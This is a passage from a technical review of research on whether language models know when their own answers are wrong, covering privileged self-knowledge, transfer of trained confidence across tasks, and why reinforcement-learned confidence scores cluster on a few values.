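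AUROC is more informative, and its results are slightly different. The two models were almost equal at predicting Llama's success, but Qwen was better than Llama at predicting Qwen's. The average own-model advantage is about 0.01, close to the figure from Kadavath and colleagues' experiment. Two pairs of smaller models also show advantages, of 0.005 and 0.009. These differences could easily be noise, though, because Xiao and colleagues' two results for Qwen2.5-7B predicting its own success from the question alone differ by 0.011.

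When the predictors could see the answer, the own-model advantage fell to about −0.02. One possible reason is that a model with a false belief tends both to give the wrong answer and to judge it correct, while another model may not share the belief. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a second model to check the first, measuring how low a probability the second assigns to the words of the first's answer. On MMLU, this measure needed no graded answers and predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty in 12 of 15 pairs of models.

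Fine-tuning might have hidden some private information, so Xiao and colleagues also tested five smaller models without training them. Qwen3-8B was the best at judging all five models' answers, including its own. Anyone who looked only at Qwen3-8B's answers would have concluded that it had privileged access. Across all the combinations, the average AUROC was 0.685 when models judged their own answers and 0.694 when they judged another model's.

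Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, had earlier found that Mistral 7B predicted LLaMA-2 7B's errors better than LLaMA-2 7B did. Mistral 7B is the stronger model, so this comparison provides little evidence about privileged access. They avoided this problem in another test by training classifiers on sentence embeddings from a separate model, which are general-purpose numerical summaries of a text. These classifiers did about as well as a probe on the answering model's own activations, though fine-tuning a whole language model did much better than either.

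Kapoor and colleagues also tested what the fine-tuned model had learned. They replaced the answers in its training data with incorrect ones but kept the original labels, so it could learn only which questions tended to get wrong answers. It still did about as well as a probe, but clearly worse than a model trained on the real answers. The full method therefore relies partly on recognizing difficult topics and partly on checking whether an answer fits the question, and another model can do both.

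### Questions on which models differ

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons on whole test sets can hide privileged access. The models they tested were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. Another model's activations may contain information about its own chance of success, which also predicts the target model's success because the two so often succeed or fail together.

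One study trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B after each model had read a question but before it answered. On the full test sets, a probe on a model's own activations did not consistently outperform the best probe on another model's activations. The study then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, the own-model probe did better for all three models on three factual datasets, but not in mathematics.

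The lead on factual questions was close to zero in the early layers, appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, and grew in later layers. This fits the idea that the private information is about whether the model has retrieved a particular fact. The difficulty of a mathematics problem may depend more on the problem itself, which is available to any model.

The advantage is small. When the researchers added the larger Qwen-3-32B as another possible outsider, the own-model probes led by 0.015 to 0.034 on the factual questions. The reported figures imply that these probes had an average AUROC across layers of about 0.50 to 0.57 on those questions, so they barely distinguished the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

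Choosing these questions also puts the outsider at a disadvantage. The target fails exactly where the outsider succeeds, so any information in the outsider's activations about its own success is misleading about the target's. The gap is good evidence that activations contain some model-specific information, but it is probably larger than the advantage an own-model probe would have in ordinary use. Ashuach and colleagues also trained and tested each probe on the same dataset, so it is unclear whether the advantage would carry over to a different one.

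### What carries over to unfamiliar questions

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, studied what a trained self-report relies on when the questions change. They trained ten open models to estimate their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, where accuracy is the probability the model gives to the correct option. They then compared the estimates with this accuracy and with the model's output consistency,

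$$1 - \frac{H(p)}{\ln M},$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts everything on one option. A model that always picks the same wrong option has a consistency of 1 and an accuracy of 0.

Confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy on questions close to the training data, and more strongly with consistency on questions further from it. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on a different category of arithmetic problems, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.23 higher than the correlation between confidence and consistency. On science and medical questions, the correlation with accuracy was 0.14 lower than the correlation with consistency.

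Yax and colleagues call the first kind of signal third-person, because the model has learned its record on certain topics much as an observer could. They call consistency first-person, because it is a property of the model's own state. Consistency was the signal that carried over, which partly supports the case for trained self-reports. The estimates still tracked consistency when the researchers read them from the network's middle layers, so the signal was not just a copy of the final output probabilities.

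However, consistency cannot reveal a confident mistake. After training on medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B greatly overestimated its accuracy on many test questions where it consistently chose a wrong option. If a model always applies a limit meant for adults to newborns, its self-reported accuracy could stay high for the same reason. An overseer can also measure consistency without a self-report, by asking the model the same question several times. Because each model predicted only its own accuracy, the experiment does not show whether another model could learn to predict the same consistency from the question.

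*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) compares training on a model's own record with training on another model's. The researchers trained models that process images and text to predict their accuracy on different kinds of task, then tested them on kinds left out of training. Training on its own record taught a model its overall accuracy, but was no better than training on another model's record at teaching it which new kinds of task it would find hard. The experiment varied whose record a model was trained on, not which model made the predictions, so it tests privileged access only indirectly. Still, if the models had strong private signals about their weaknesses, training on their own records should have helped them use those signals.

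### Frontier models and written reasoning

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks. If the answers reflected each model's own strengths, a model that said yes to a question should usually do better on it than a model that said no. On general-knowledge questions, the rank correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance was only 0.037, and it disappeared for pairs of models with similar accuracy.

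One set of mathematics problems seemed to be an exception, but models trained to reason were often solving those problems before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, because they wanted to test whether a model can judge its ability without attempting the problem. An overseer would have less reason to exclude it, because confidence based on an attempt is still useful.

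Moran and Whiting also compared a model's own judgement, sampled 20 times, with the average of one judgement from each model. The group average predicted the model's success better in six of seven cases. For Claude 3 Haiku on general-knowledge questions, the AUROC was 0.750 for the group and 0.622 for the model itself. Averaging over many models removes noise, which gives the group an advantage unrelated to self-knowledge. The models also hadn't been trained to make these reports, and training might teach a model to use information it otherwise doesn't use.

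When a model writes out its reasoning, another model can read it too. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) had DeepSeek R1-32B reason at length before giving an answer and a confidence. On 270 questions, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.851. GPT-4o-mini, which saw only the reasoning, produced an uncertainty score with an AUROC of 0.841. The two scores were about equally good at detecting errors, although their rank correlation was only 0.57.

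RLCR, the method of Damani and colleagues, was better calibrated than an outside classifier, but this lead depended on a written analysis. If the useful information is in that text, an external correctness model could use it too.

### Self-knowledge about other things

Stronger claims of introspection usually concern something other than whether a model's answers are correct. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations. The model predicted its own behavior more accurately than a second model did after training on records of that behavior. Ashuach and colleagues note that this advantage was often limited to simple settings and did not consistently extend to unfamiliar tasks.

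Later tests of behavior have had conflicting results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers help predict its behavior more than other models' explanations do. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to how they will behave. But *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that models had no consistent advantage on their own behavior, and a stronger Qwen model could explain Llama's behavior better than Llama did.

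In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey inserted the activation pattern for a concept into a model and checked whether the model's reports about its own state changed accordingly. They did in some circumstances, most often in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested. Lindsey describes this as a limited, functional form of introspective awareness.

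Song and colleagues object that a report about an internal state may rest on evidence that anyone could use. For example, some models can tell whether they are generating text at a high or low temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is). According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Song and colleagues found that a different model can infer the temperature equally well from the prompt and the text. They also found that a model's judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

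In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a similar objection to tests like Lindsey's. They found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from manipulation of the input, which suggests that the models detected something unusual without identifying its source.

Even if these introspective abilities are real, they would not show whether a model's answers are true. A model could predict with certainty which dose it will recommend for a newborn, and the dose could still be wrong. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), which addresses correctness more directly, reports that a model's internal activations predict which errors it can correct, beyond what its output probabilities and stated confidence reveal. This shows that a model's reports leave out some internal information, but another model might be able to supply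 it too.

### Carrying over without privileged access

A trained self-report can work on unfamiliar questions even if the model has no private information. Obscure facts and ambiguous wording make questions hard in many subjects, and a model that learns to recognize them in one set of questions can recognize them in another. Kapoor and colleagues' training data contained almost no social science, yet their trained estimates worked about as well on MMLU's social science questions as on other subjects. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to skills that a model can also use to judge other models' answers.

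RLCR's better ranking on unfamiliar datasets is therefore not evidence of privileged access. Damani and colleagues trained the model's answers and confidence together, which may have made its reasoning easier to judge. A direct test would be to give another equally able model the RLCR model's full reasoning, train it on the same labels and compare the two on new datasets.

Privileged access would not guarantee calibrated self-reports either. When a model has stored a dose only weakly, its answers may be right less often for newborns than for adults, so the hospital would still need graded answers about newborns to correct the self-reports.

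There is little evidence that a model has a large advantage in predicting its own errors, so the choice between self-reports and an outside predictor depends more on practical matters. The outside predictor can be stronger than the answering model, and it may not make the same factual errors. But a hospital that already uses the strongest model available may have no stronger model to use as the predictor.

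## How far does trained confidence carry from one task to another?

When a model that has learned to state its confidence is given a new kind of task, its ranking of answers by confidence and its overall level of confidence could each carry over. If only the ranking carried over from questions about adults to questions about newborns, a hospital could still send the least confident newborn answers to the pharmacist first, but it could not keep the 0.9 threshold it had set on the adult questions.

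### Arithmetic with GPT-3

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence after answering arithmetic questions. They divided addition and subtraction questions into sub-tasks by operation, number of digits and number format. They set the target confidence for every question in a sub-task to GPT-3's accuracy on 100 sample questions from that sub-task. GPT-3's answers stayed fixed, so training could improve only its stated confidence.

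They then tested the model on two other sets of questions. "Multi-answer" questions, such as naming any prime number below 100, have several right answers and were easier for GPT-3 than the training questions. "Multiply-divide" questions were harder. The paper's results for a constant guess imply that GPT-3 was right on about 26% of the training questions, 58% of Multi-answer and 18% of Multiply-divide.

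The comparison included two confidence scores based on token probabilities. The first, which required no training, was the probability GPT-3 assigned to its answer, and the second was a trained version of P(True). Calibration error here is ECE, computed with equal numbers of answers in each bin.

| Confidence from | Brier score, Multi-answer | Calibration error, Multi-answer | Brier score, Multiply-divide | Calibration error, Multiply-divide |
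|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, trained | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| P(True), trained | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Answer probability, untrained | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Constant fitted on training questions | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

The stated confidence was the best of the four on Multi-answer. On Multiply-divide, it did no better than the constant, and the untrained answer probability had the best Brier score. The stated confidence was too low on the easier questions and probably too high on the harder ones, since a model that is right 18% of the time can't be underconfident by much.

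The stated number's lead on Multi-answer seems to come from its overall level of confidence. A Brier score is roughly a penalty for miscalibration plus a remainder that depends on ranking. The penalty is at least the square of the calibration error, and subtracting that square leaves a remainder of at most about 0.19 for both the stated number and the trained P(True). The results therefore provide no evidence that the stated number ranked answers better, and a correction fitted on some Multi-answer labels might have removed most of its lead. Both signals carried some ranking information, because their remainders are below 0.24, the score of the best constant confidence on Multi-answer.

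When Lin and colleagues trained the model on Multiply-divide instead, the stated number's calibration error was 0.099 on addition and subtraction but 0.407 on Multi-answer, slightly worse than the constant's 0.395. They point out that confidence above 50% was rare in this training set, although it was appropriate for most Multi-answer tasks.

One experiment tested whether GPT-3 had merely learned crude signs of difficulty. A logistic regression that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.297 on Multi-answer and 0.177 on Multiply-divide. GPT-3, fine-tuned to choose one of five confidence categories, scored 0.290 and 0.127. Crude signs could therefore account for most of its performance on Multi-answer but not on Multiply-divide. GPT-3 was also almost as well calibrated after seeing 50 examples in its prompt as after fine-tuning.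 This suggests that it already had useful information about difficulty and only needed to learn how to report it.

### From trivia to stories, code and mathematics

Those questions were all arithmetic, but Kadavath and colleagues tested much larger changes of task. They trained a 52-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA alone to estimate P(IK), its chance of answering a question correctly. They then tested it on arithmetic, story completion (supplying the last word of a passage), writing Python functions and GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They trained a second version on the first four tasks in the table, so only GSM8K tests its transfer.

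| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

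The confidence of the model trained on trivia separated right answers from wrong ones better on arithmetic than on trivia, perhaps because the number of digits shows how hard a sum is. Its Brier score was worse on arithmetic, though, and improved from 0.194 to 0.042 when arithmetic was added to the training data. The separation had little room to improve, so most of that gain must have come from correcting the overall level of confidence.

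On story completion, the trivia-trained model gave low confidence estimates to almost everything. Its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 0.5. Estimates outside the training task were mostly too low, so a hospital relying on them would send the pharmacist many correct answers.

Training on more tasks improved calibration on GSM8K but changed the direction of the error. The model trained on trivia was mostly underconfident, while the model trained on four tasks was overconfident. An overseer who had learned to treat the first model's estimates as too low would have misread the second's. Kadavath and colleagues note that the Brier scores on GSM8K look better than they should, because the model failed most of the problems and low estimates on failed problems earn good scores.

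P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the training questions had come without any. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave a P(IK) of 18%, which rose to 78% when the relevant Wikipedia article came before the question. Hints towards the solution of a GSM8K problem also raised P(IK), while irrelevant hints lowered it. Wrong hints raised it too, though less than correct ones. A hospital that added a dosing guideline to the prompt might therefore see confidence rise even if the guideline was out of date.

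### More varied training data

Kapoor and colleagues trained a version of P(True) on a mixture of 16 datasets. They trained only small matrices added to the network and left the original weights unchanged. A penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions lowered ECE from 0.299 to 0.108. They then fitted a temperature on 2,000 held-out examples from the same mixture, so their method combines a trained self-report with post-hoc calibration.

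The full training set had about 20,000 graded answers, but training on 1,000 worked almost as well, and the benefit of adding more shrank after about 5,000. Many organizations could collect that many, although a scaling rule needs far fewer.

The trained estimates carried over between question formats. Models trained on open-ended questions did well on multiple-choice ones, but transfer in the other direction was harder. A probe on the frozen model's activations transferred poorly from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, but the fully trained method transferred well and even beat a probe trained directly on open-ended questions. On a set that mixed answerable questions with ones that have no known answer, the trained models were calibrated on the answerable questions and gave the others lower confidence than untrained models did.

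Programming was a harder test because the training mixture contained no code. Kapoor and colleagues used 62 easy problems from a coding competition site and compared the trained estimate with an untrained P(True).

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained | ECE, untrained | ECE, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 17 | 0.662 | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.214 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 13 | 0.471 | 0.702 | 0.527 | 0.561 |
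| LLaMA-2-7B | 2 | 0.569 | 0.800 | 0.410 | 0.464 |

Training improved the ranking for all three models but improved calibration for only one. The samples are small, and the AUROC for LLaMA-2-7B depends on where two right answers fell in the ranking. The calibration errors are clearer. Mistral-7B-Instruct solved 21% of the problems, so an ECE of 0.561 means its average confidence was about 75%.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth found a similar pattern with GPT-4.1-mini in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025). For each training question, they sampled several answers and measured how often the model gave its most common one. They then looked up how accurate the model was when it was that consistent, and trained it to state that accuracy as its confidence. The training data covered academic questions, school mathematics and trivia.

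On new questions from the three training datasets, expected calibration error (ECE) fell to between 0.04 and 0.08. Results were weaker on three unfamiliar datasets. Some models were also trained on a second task, choosing which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly.

| Unfamiliar dataset | Measure | Before training | Trained to state confidence | Trained on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
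| MetaMedQA (medicine) | AUROC | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| | ECE | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| LegalBench (law) | AUROC | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| | ECE | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | AUROC | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| | ECE | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The ranking improved on all three datasets, but calibration on TruthfulQA got worse, probably because the model was much more accurate there than on the three training datasets. Before training, its confidence on TruthfulQA clustered around 0.9, so an ECE of 0.10 suggests accuracy of about 80%. On the training datasets, the untrained ECE was between 0.41 and 0.75, which similarly suggests accuracy of about 15% to 50%. A model that had learned to state the low confidence appropriate for those datasets would be too cautious on TruthfulQA.

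Steyvers and colleagues also trained the model to state its raw consistency, without converting it to accuracy. On the academic questions, the ranking was nearly as good as with the conversion (AUROC 0.65 instead of 0.68), but the confidence level was much less accurate (ECE 0.31 instead of 0.05). The model could learn most of the ranking from its own consistency, but needed graded answers to learn the level. Those grades came from the training datasets, which would explain why the level was less reliable on other datasets.

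Training a model on only one of the two confidence tasks, comparing questions or stating confidence, did not reliably improve its performance on the other. This counts against the idea that training gives a model general access to a single internal sense of certainty. Training on both tasks improved stated confidence on all three unfamiliar datasets, and with Llama-3.1-70B it also improved average results.

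### Reasoning tasks and retrieval tasks

*Confidence is Not Universal*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that no single kind of confidence training works for every task. It divides tasks into two families: reasoning tasks, such as mathematics problems, where the model works out the answer, and retrieval and copying tasks, where it finds the answer in a text and reproduces it. Confidence training carried over between tasks within each family. Confidence training on retrieval tasks did not carry over to reasoning tasks, and training across families made both calibration and accuracy worse.

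Within the reasoning family, the training often improved calibration while keeping or raising accuracy. It also led the models to check their own work and to vary the length of their reasoning with their confidence. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, report the same behavior in two small models. They sampled ten solutions to each GSM8K problem and trained each model to state the share that were right. The loss applied only to the confidence, not to the reasoning or the answer. They then tested the models on competition mathematics (MATH-500) and school science questions (ARC-Challenge).

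| Model and test | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 0.412 → 0.566 | 0.496 → 0.630 | 0.473 → 0.178 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, ARC-Challenge | 0.654 → 0.695 | 0.539 → 0.726 | 0.225 → 0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 0.550 → 0.564 | 0.599 → 0.603 | 0.379 → 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ARC-Challenge | 0.521 → 0.568 | 0.541 → 0.616 | 0.166 → 0.111 |

After training, about 20% of the LLaMA model's GSM8K solutions included self-checking, up from less than 1.5% before training. When the trained model had to state its confidence before reasoning, its accuracy fell below that of the untrained model.

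Part of the improvement in ECE came without learning which problems were hard. As a control, Jang and colleagues trained the LLaMA model on random confidence labels. On GSM8K, its ECE was only 0.05 higher than with the real labels, so random labels produced about two-thirds of the reduction. An overconfident model can become better calibrated just by stating lower confidence, and temperature scaling would lower its confidence too.

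According to *Confidence is Not Universal*, confidence learned on retrieval misleads a model about reasoning because confidence means something different in each task family. The paper separates it into two parts: evidence localization uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model has found the right part of the source, and reasoning uncertainty, which is doubt about the steps that lead to the answer. Separating the two restored transfer between the families, using only supervised fine-tuning.

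Suppose a nurse asks what dose to give a 3.2-kilogram baby, and the prompt contains a guideline that gives doses per kilogram. The model has a 95% chance of finding the right line and, if it does, a 60% chance of calculating the dose correctly, so its chance of success is 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%. A model that had learned confidence only from questions about what a guideline says might report close to 95%, because finding the line was the difficult part of those questions. If it estimated the two chances separately and multiplied them, its reported confidence would also reflect the risk of a calculation error.

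Other studies support a divide between calculation and factual recall. Moran and Whiting trained a separate classifier on features of the reasoning that models wrote while judging whether they could answer a question. The classifier transferred between two mathematics benchmarks, with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.68, but did no better than chance between calculation and factual recall. Even within factual recall, it transferred from reading comprehension to law (AUROC 0.67) but not from law to reading comprehension (0.51).

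However, the boundary cannot be strict. Training with RLCR on HotpotQA improved average calibration across unfamiliar datasets, including mathematics, without lowering average accuracy. HotpotQA questions require both finding facts and combining them, so training on them may teach a model to judge both kinds of uncertainty. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), reinforcement learning on HotpotQA improved confidence on a set of medical cases, but training on the medical cases did not help with HotpotQA. The paper suggests that the two tasks differ in how complex their reasoning is. If so, transfer depends on which task is used for training as well as on how similar the tasks are.

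A separate predictor may carry over to new tasks better than a self-report. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on about 40,000 mathematics problems by ordinary reinforcement learning. Alongside each model, they trained a small network to predict from its internal activations whether each answer was right. With the 8-billion-parameter model, this network averaged an ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.896 across five mathematics datasets, compared with 0.105 and 0.857 for RLCR. Its lead was larger on factual questions. RLCR was also 9.9 percentage points less accurate on the mathematics datasets.

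This result conflicts with that of Damani and colleagues, whose linear probe transferred much worse than RLCR. One difference is that Ni and colleagues trained their network on answers from every stage of the model's training, including many early mistakes. This network transferred better than one of the same design trained only on the finished model's answers, so the poor transfer of earlier probes may have been partly due to their training data.

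### CogAlign

Most of these methods train a model to state how often its sampled answers are right. Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, a paper at the AAAI conference in 2026, also take account of how its wrong answers vary. Their method, CogAlign, samples ten answers to each question and groups them by meaning. Let $s$ be the share that are right, $a$ the share in which the model declines to answer, and $h$ the entropy of the answers that are not right, scaled so that 0 means they are all the same and 1 is the most varied that ten answers can be. The target confidence is

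$$t = \begin{cases} s + 0.25\,(1-s)\,h & \text{if } s > 0,\\ 0.25\,(1-a)(1-h) & \text{if } s = 0.\end{cases}$$

(When $s = 0$, $h$ leaves out the answers in which the model declines.)

If six answers are right and four are wrong in four different ways, $h$ is about 0.60 and the target is 0.66. If the four wrong answers are all the same, the target stays at 0.60. The higher target in the first case makes sense, because a right answer with no strong competitor is more likely to be the model's final answer.

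The second line is harder to justify for an overseer. The target confidence is 0 if all ten answers are wrong and different, but 0.25 if all ten give the same wrong answer. Li and colleagues want the report to reflect the model's internal belief, which is firmer when the model repeats an error. But a hospital wants low confidence in both cases, and the repeated error is more dangerous because asking the model again would not reveal it.

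Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B were trained by reinforcement learning on TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA, then tested on four unfamiliar datasets covering science, sports, multi-step reasoning and school examinations. The table gives averages over the four. The last row, calculated from the published accuracies, shows the result if each model always gave its average accuracy on the training datasets as its confidence.

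| Confidence from | ECE, Llama | AUROC, Llama | ECE, Mistral | AUROC, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained report | 0.275 | 0.559 | 0.234 | 0.571 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.095 | 0.645 | 0.095 | 0.645 |
| CogAlign, share right as target | 0.089 | 0.642 | 0.106 | 0.667 |
| CogAlign, full target | 0.066 | 0.654 | 0.061 | 0.692 |
| Constant from training datasets | 0.066 | 0.500 | 0.059 | 0.500 |

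A constant confidence level matches CogAlign's seemingly excellent calibration. Both models' average accuracy hardly changed between the training and test datasets, so a level learned in training was still about right. The comparison did not include temperature or Platt scaling, and Platt scaling could have produced that constant. AUROC is better evidence of transfer, and it rose by 0.095 for Llama and 0.121 for Mistral.

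CogAlign was sometimes less well calibrated than Rewarding Doubt. With Llama on the sports questions, where that model's accuracy was lowest, CogAlign's ECE was 0.140 and Rewarding Doubt's was 0.075. With Mistral on the school examinations, the figures were 0.062 and 0.032. The richer target helped mainly on the sports questions, where using only the share of right answers gave an ECE of 0.213 for Llama and 0.184 for Mistral.

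### Predicting the error on a new task

Across these studies, training usually improved the ranking of answers by confidence on new subjects and formats, though sometimes by very little. Transfer failed most clearly between tasks that involve recalling or finding facts and tasks that involve working answers out. The level of confidence was less reliable even between similar tasks, as GPT-3's results on different kinds of arithmetic show.

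On a new task, a model's average confidence tends to err towards the accuracy it had in training. GPT-3 was underconfident on easier arithmetic, and two of the models that Kapoor and colleagues trained were far too confident on programming problems that they mostly failed. Training with RLCR likewise left confidence too low on everyday reasoning and too high on obscure facts. The P(IK) model trained on trivia is an exception, because it was underconfident on GSM8K even though those problems were hard for it. An unfamiliar style of question may lower confidence regardless of difficulty, so an overseer who knows only that a task is harder can't be sure whether the model will be overconfident or underconfident.

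Questions about newborns resemble questions about adults in subject and wording, so a trained ranking has a good chance of carrying over. If the model is right less often on newborns, its confidence will probably be too high. The risk is greater if the task also shifts from retrieval to reasoning, for example if most adult questions asked for a standard dose that the model could look up, while the newborn questions require a calculation from the baby's weight.

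## Why trained reports cluster on a few values

Training with RLCR left a model's confidence too low on easy datasets and too high on hard ones. One possible reason is that the model uses only a small part of the scale. Rodriguez and Rohrbach noticed that RLCR's scores cluster on a few values. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) attribute this to reinforcement learning, which they argue mostly moves a model between a few frequently used scores and does little to teach it to judge each answer. Such a model's confidence could match its average accuracy on questions about adults, yet none of those scores might suit questions about newborns.

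The clustering exists before training starts. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each mathematics question in their training set from three open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. All three gave a confidence below 0.5 to fewer than 5% of their answers, and gave high confidence to most of their wrong answers too.

### The learning signal for a rare number

Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model actually states. Suppose that after a given answer the model chooses among confidence values $c_1, \dots, c_K$ with probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected calibration reward for stating $c_i$ is

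$$u_i = -\big[p(1-p) + (c_i - p)^2\big].$$

Let $J = \sum_i \pi_i u_i$ be the average reward, and let $\eta_i$ be the logit from which the model computes $\pi_i$. Wang and colleagues show that

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

The bracket measures how much better $c_i$ is than the model's usual choice. But the factor $\pi_i$ makes the learning signal small whenever the model rarely states $c_i$, however good that value would be. (RLCR's extra reward for a right answer doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so it drops out.)

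Suppose a model is right on 30% of questions about newborns, and states 0.95 in 98% of cases and 0.30 in the other 2%. The expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.30 and about 0.63 for stating 0.95, so the average penalty is 0.624. The signal in favor of 0.30 is how often the model states it times how far its penalty falls below the average, which is 0.02 × (0.624 − 0.210), or about 0.008. If the model stated each number half the time, the signal would be 0.5 × (0.421 − 0.210), or about 0.106, which is 13 times as large.

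Sampling makes this worse because training compares a small group of answers to the same question, eight in these experiments. In 85% of such groups, all eight answers would have a confidence of 0.95, so those groups would contain no evidence that 0.30 is better.

The result is about how fast the model learns, and the model may still learn to state 0.30. The signal for 0.30 never reaches zero, and it grows as the model states 0.30 more often. Real models also use a wider spread of values than the model in the example. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B gave its most common value in a third of its answers to mathematics questions, and one of its top three in about two-thirds. But most of the common values were high, so low values were rare at the start of training, much as in the example.

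### Confidence that barely follows accuracy

Wang and colleagues tested the RLCR model on two mathematics sets, MATH-500 and the harder MinervaMath. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Both figures are percentage points. Accuracy fell from 90.8% to 51.8%, and confidence fell from roughly 84% to 75%. (The paper doesn't give the unit of the 9.7, but a proportional fall would put confidence on MATH-500 about 8 points below accuracy, which is impossible with the reported ECE of 0.075.)

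Clustered reports can also produce a good ECE by luck. On DROP, a set of questions about short passages, one trained model was right 83% of the time and had an ECE of 0.023, because the confidence values it reported most often happened to lie near 0.83, but its AUROC was 0.59. When Wang and colleagues spread out its confidence, AUROC rose to 0.76 but ECE worsened to 0.136.

Training can do more than move a model between favourite values. During training with RLCR and two similar methods, ECE improved from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but AUROC fell from above 0.70 to between 0.64 and 0.68. On the test sets, however, the RLCR model ranked answers better than the untrained one. Its average AUROC was 0.82 against 0.72 on mathematics and 0.69 against 0.66 on unfamiliar datasets, so it had learned something about individual answers even though it reported only a few values.

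### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, an earlier attempt to improve on RLCR, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) changed how the reward is applied to the model's output. RLCR gives the whole output a single reward, so a penalty for a badly chosen confidence score also discourages the reasoning that came before it. They argue that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration when a model is overconfident. Making right answers more likely raises average confidence, because right answers tend to have higher confidence, while better calibration requires lower confidence. Their proof overstates the conflict because it treats accuracy as fixed when deriving the calibration gradient, although higher accuracy would also narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy.

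Their method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), rewards the words of the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the words of the confidence only for calibration. The confidence reward is $-|q - t|$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and

$$t = \lambda\,\bar{y} + (1-\lambda)\,y.$$

Here $y$ is 1 if this answer is right and 0 if wrong, and $\bar{y}$ is the share of right answers in the group sampled for the same question. The group share is a less noisy measure of the question's difficulty than a single outcome, but it is the same for every answer in the group, so the target must also include $y$ to distinguish between them.

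On five mathematics tests, DCPO had an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. Without the separation, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258. Later studies have not consistently found DCPO more accurate than RLCR. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also found DCPO more accurate on mathematics, by 72.2% to 68.2%, but Wang and colleagues found RLCR slightly more accurate, by 65.3% to 64.7%.

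Using absolute error is a weakness. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the target is about 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. The average absolute error is 0.15 if the model always states 0.85, but 0.21 if it states the true figure of 0.70. The reward therefore favors overconfidence on this question, and underconfidence on questions the model usually gets wrong. Squared error with the same targets would favor 0.70. Ma and colleagues prove that their approach leads to calibrated confidence, but the proof assumes a proper scoring rule, and absolute error isn't one.

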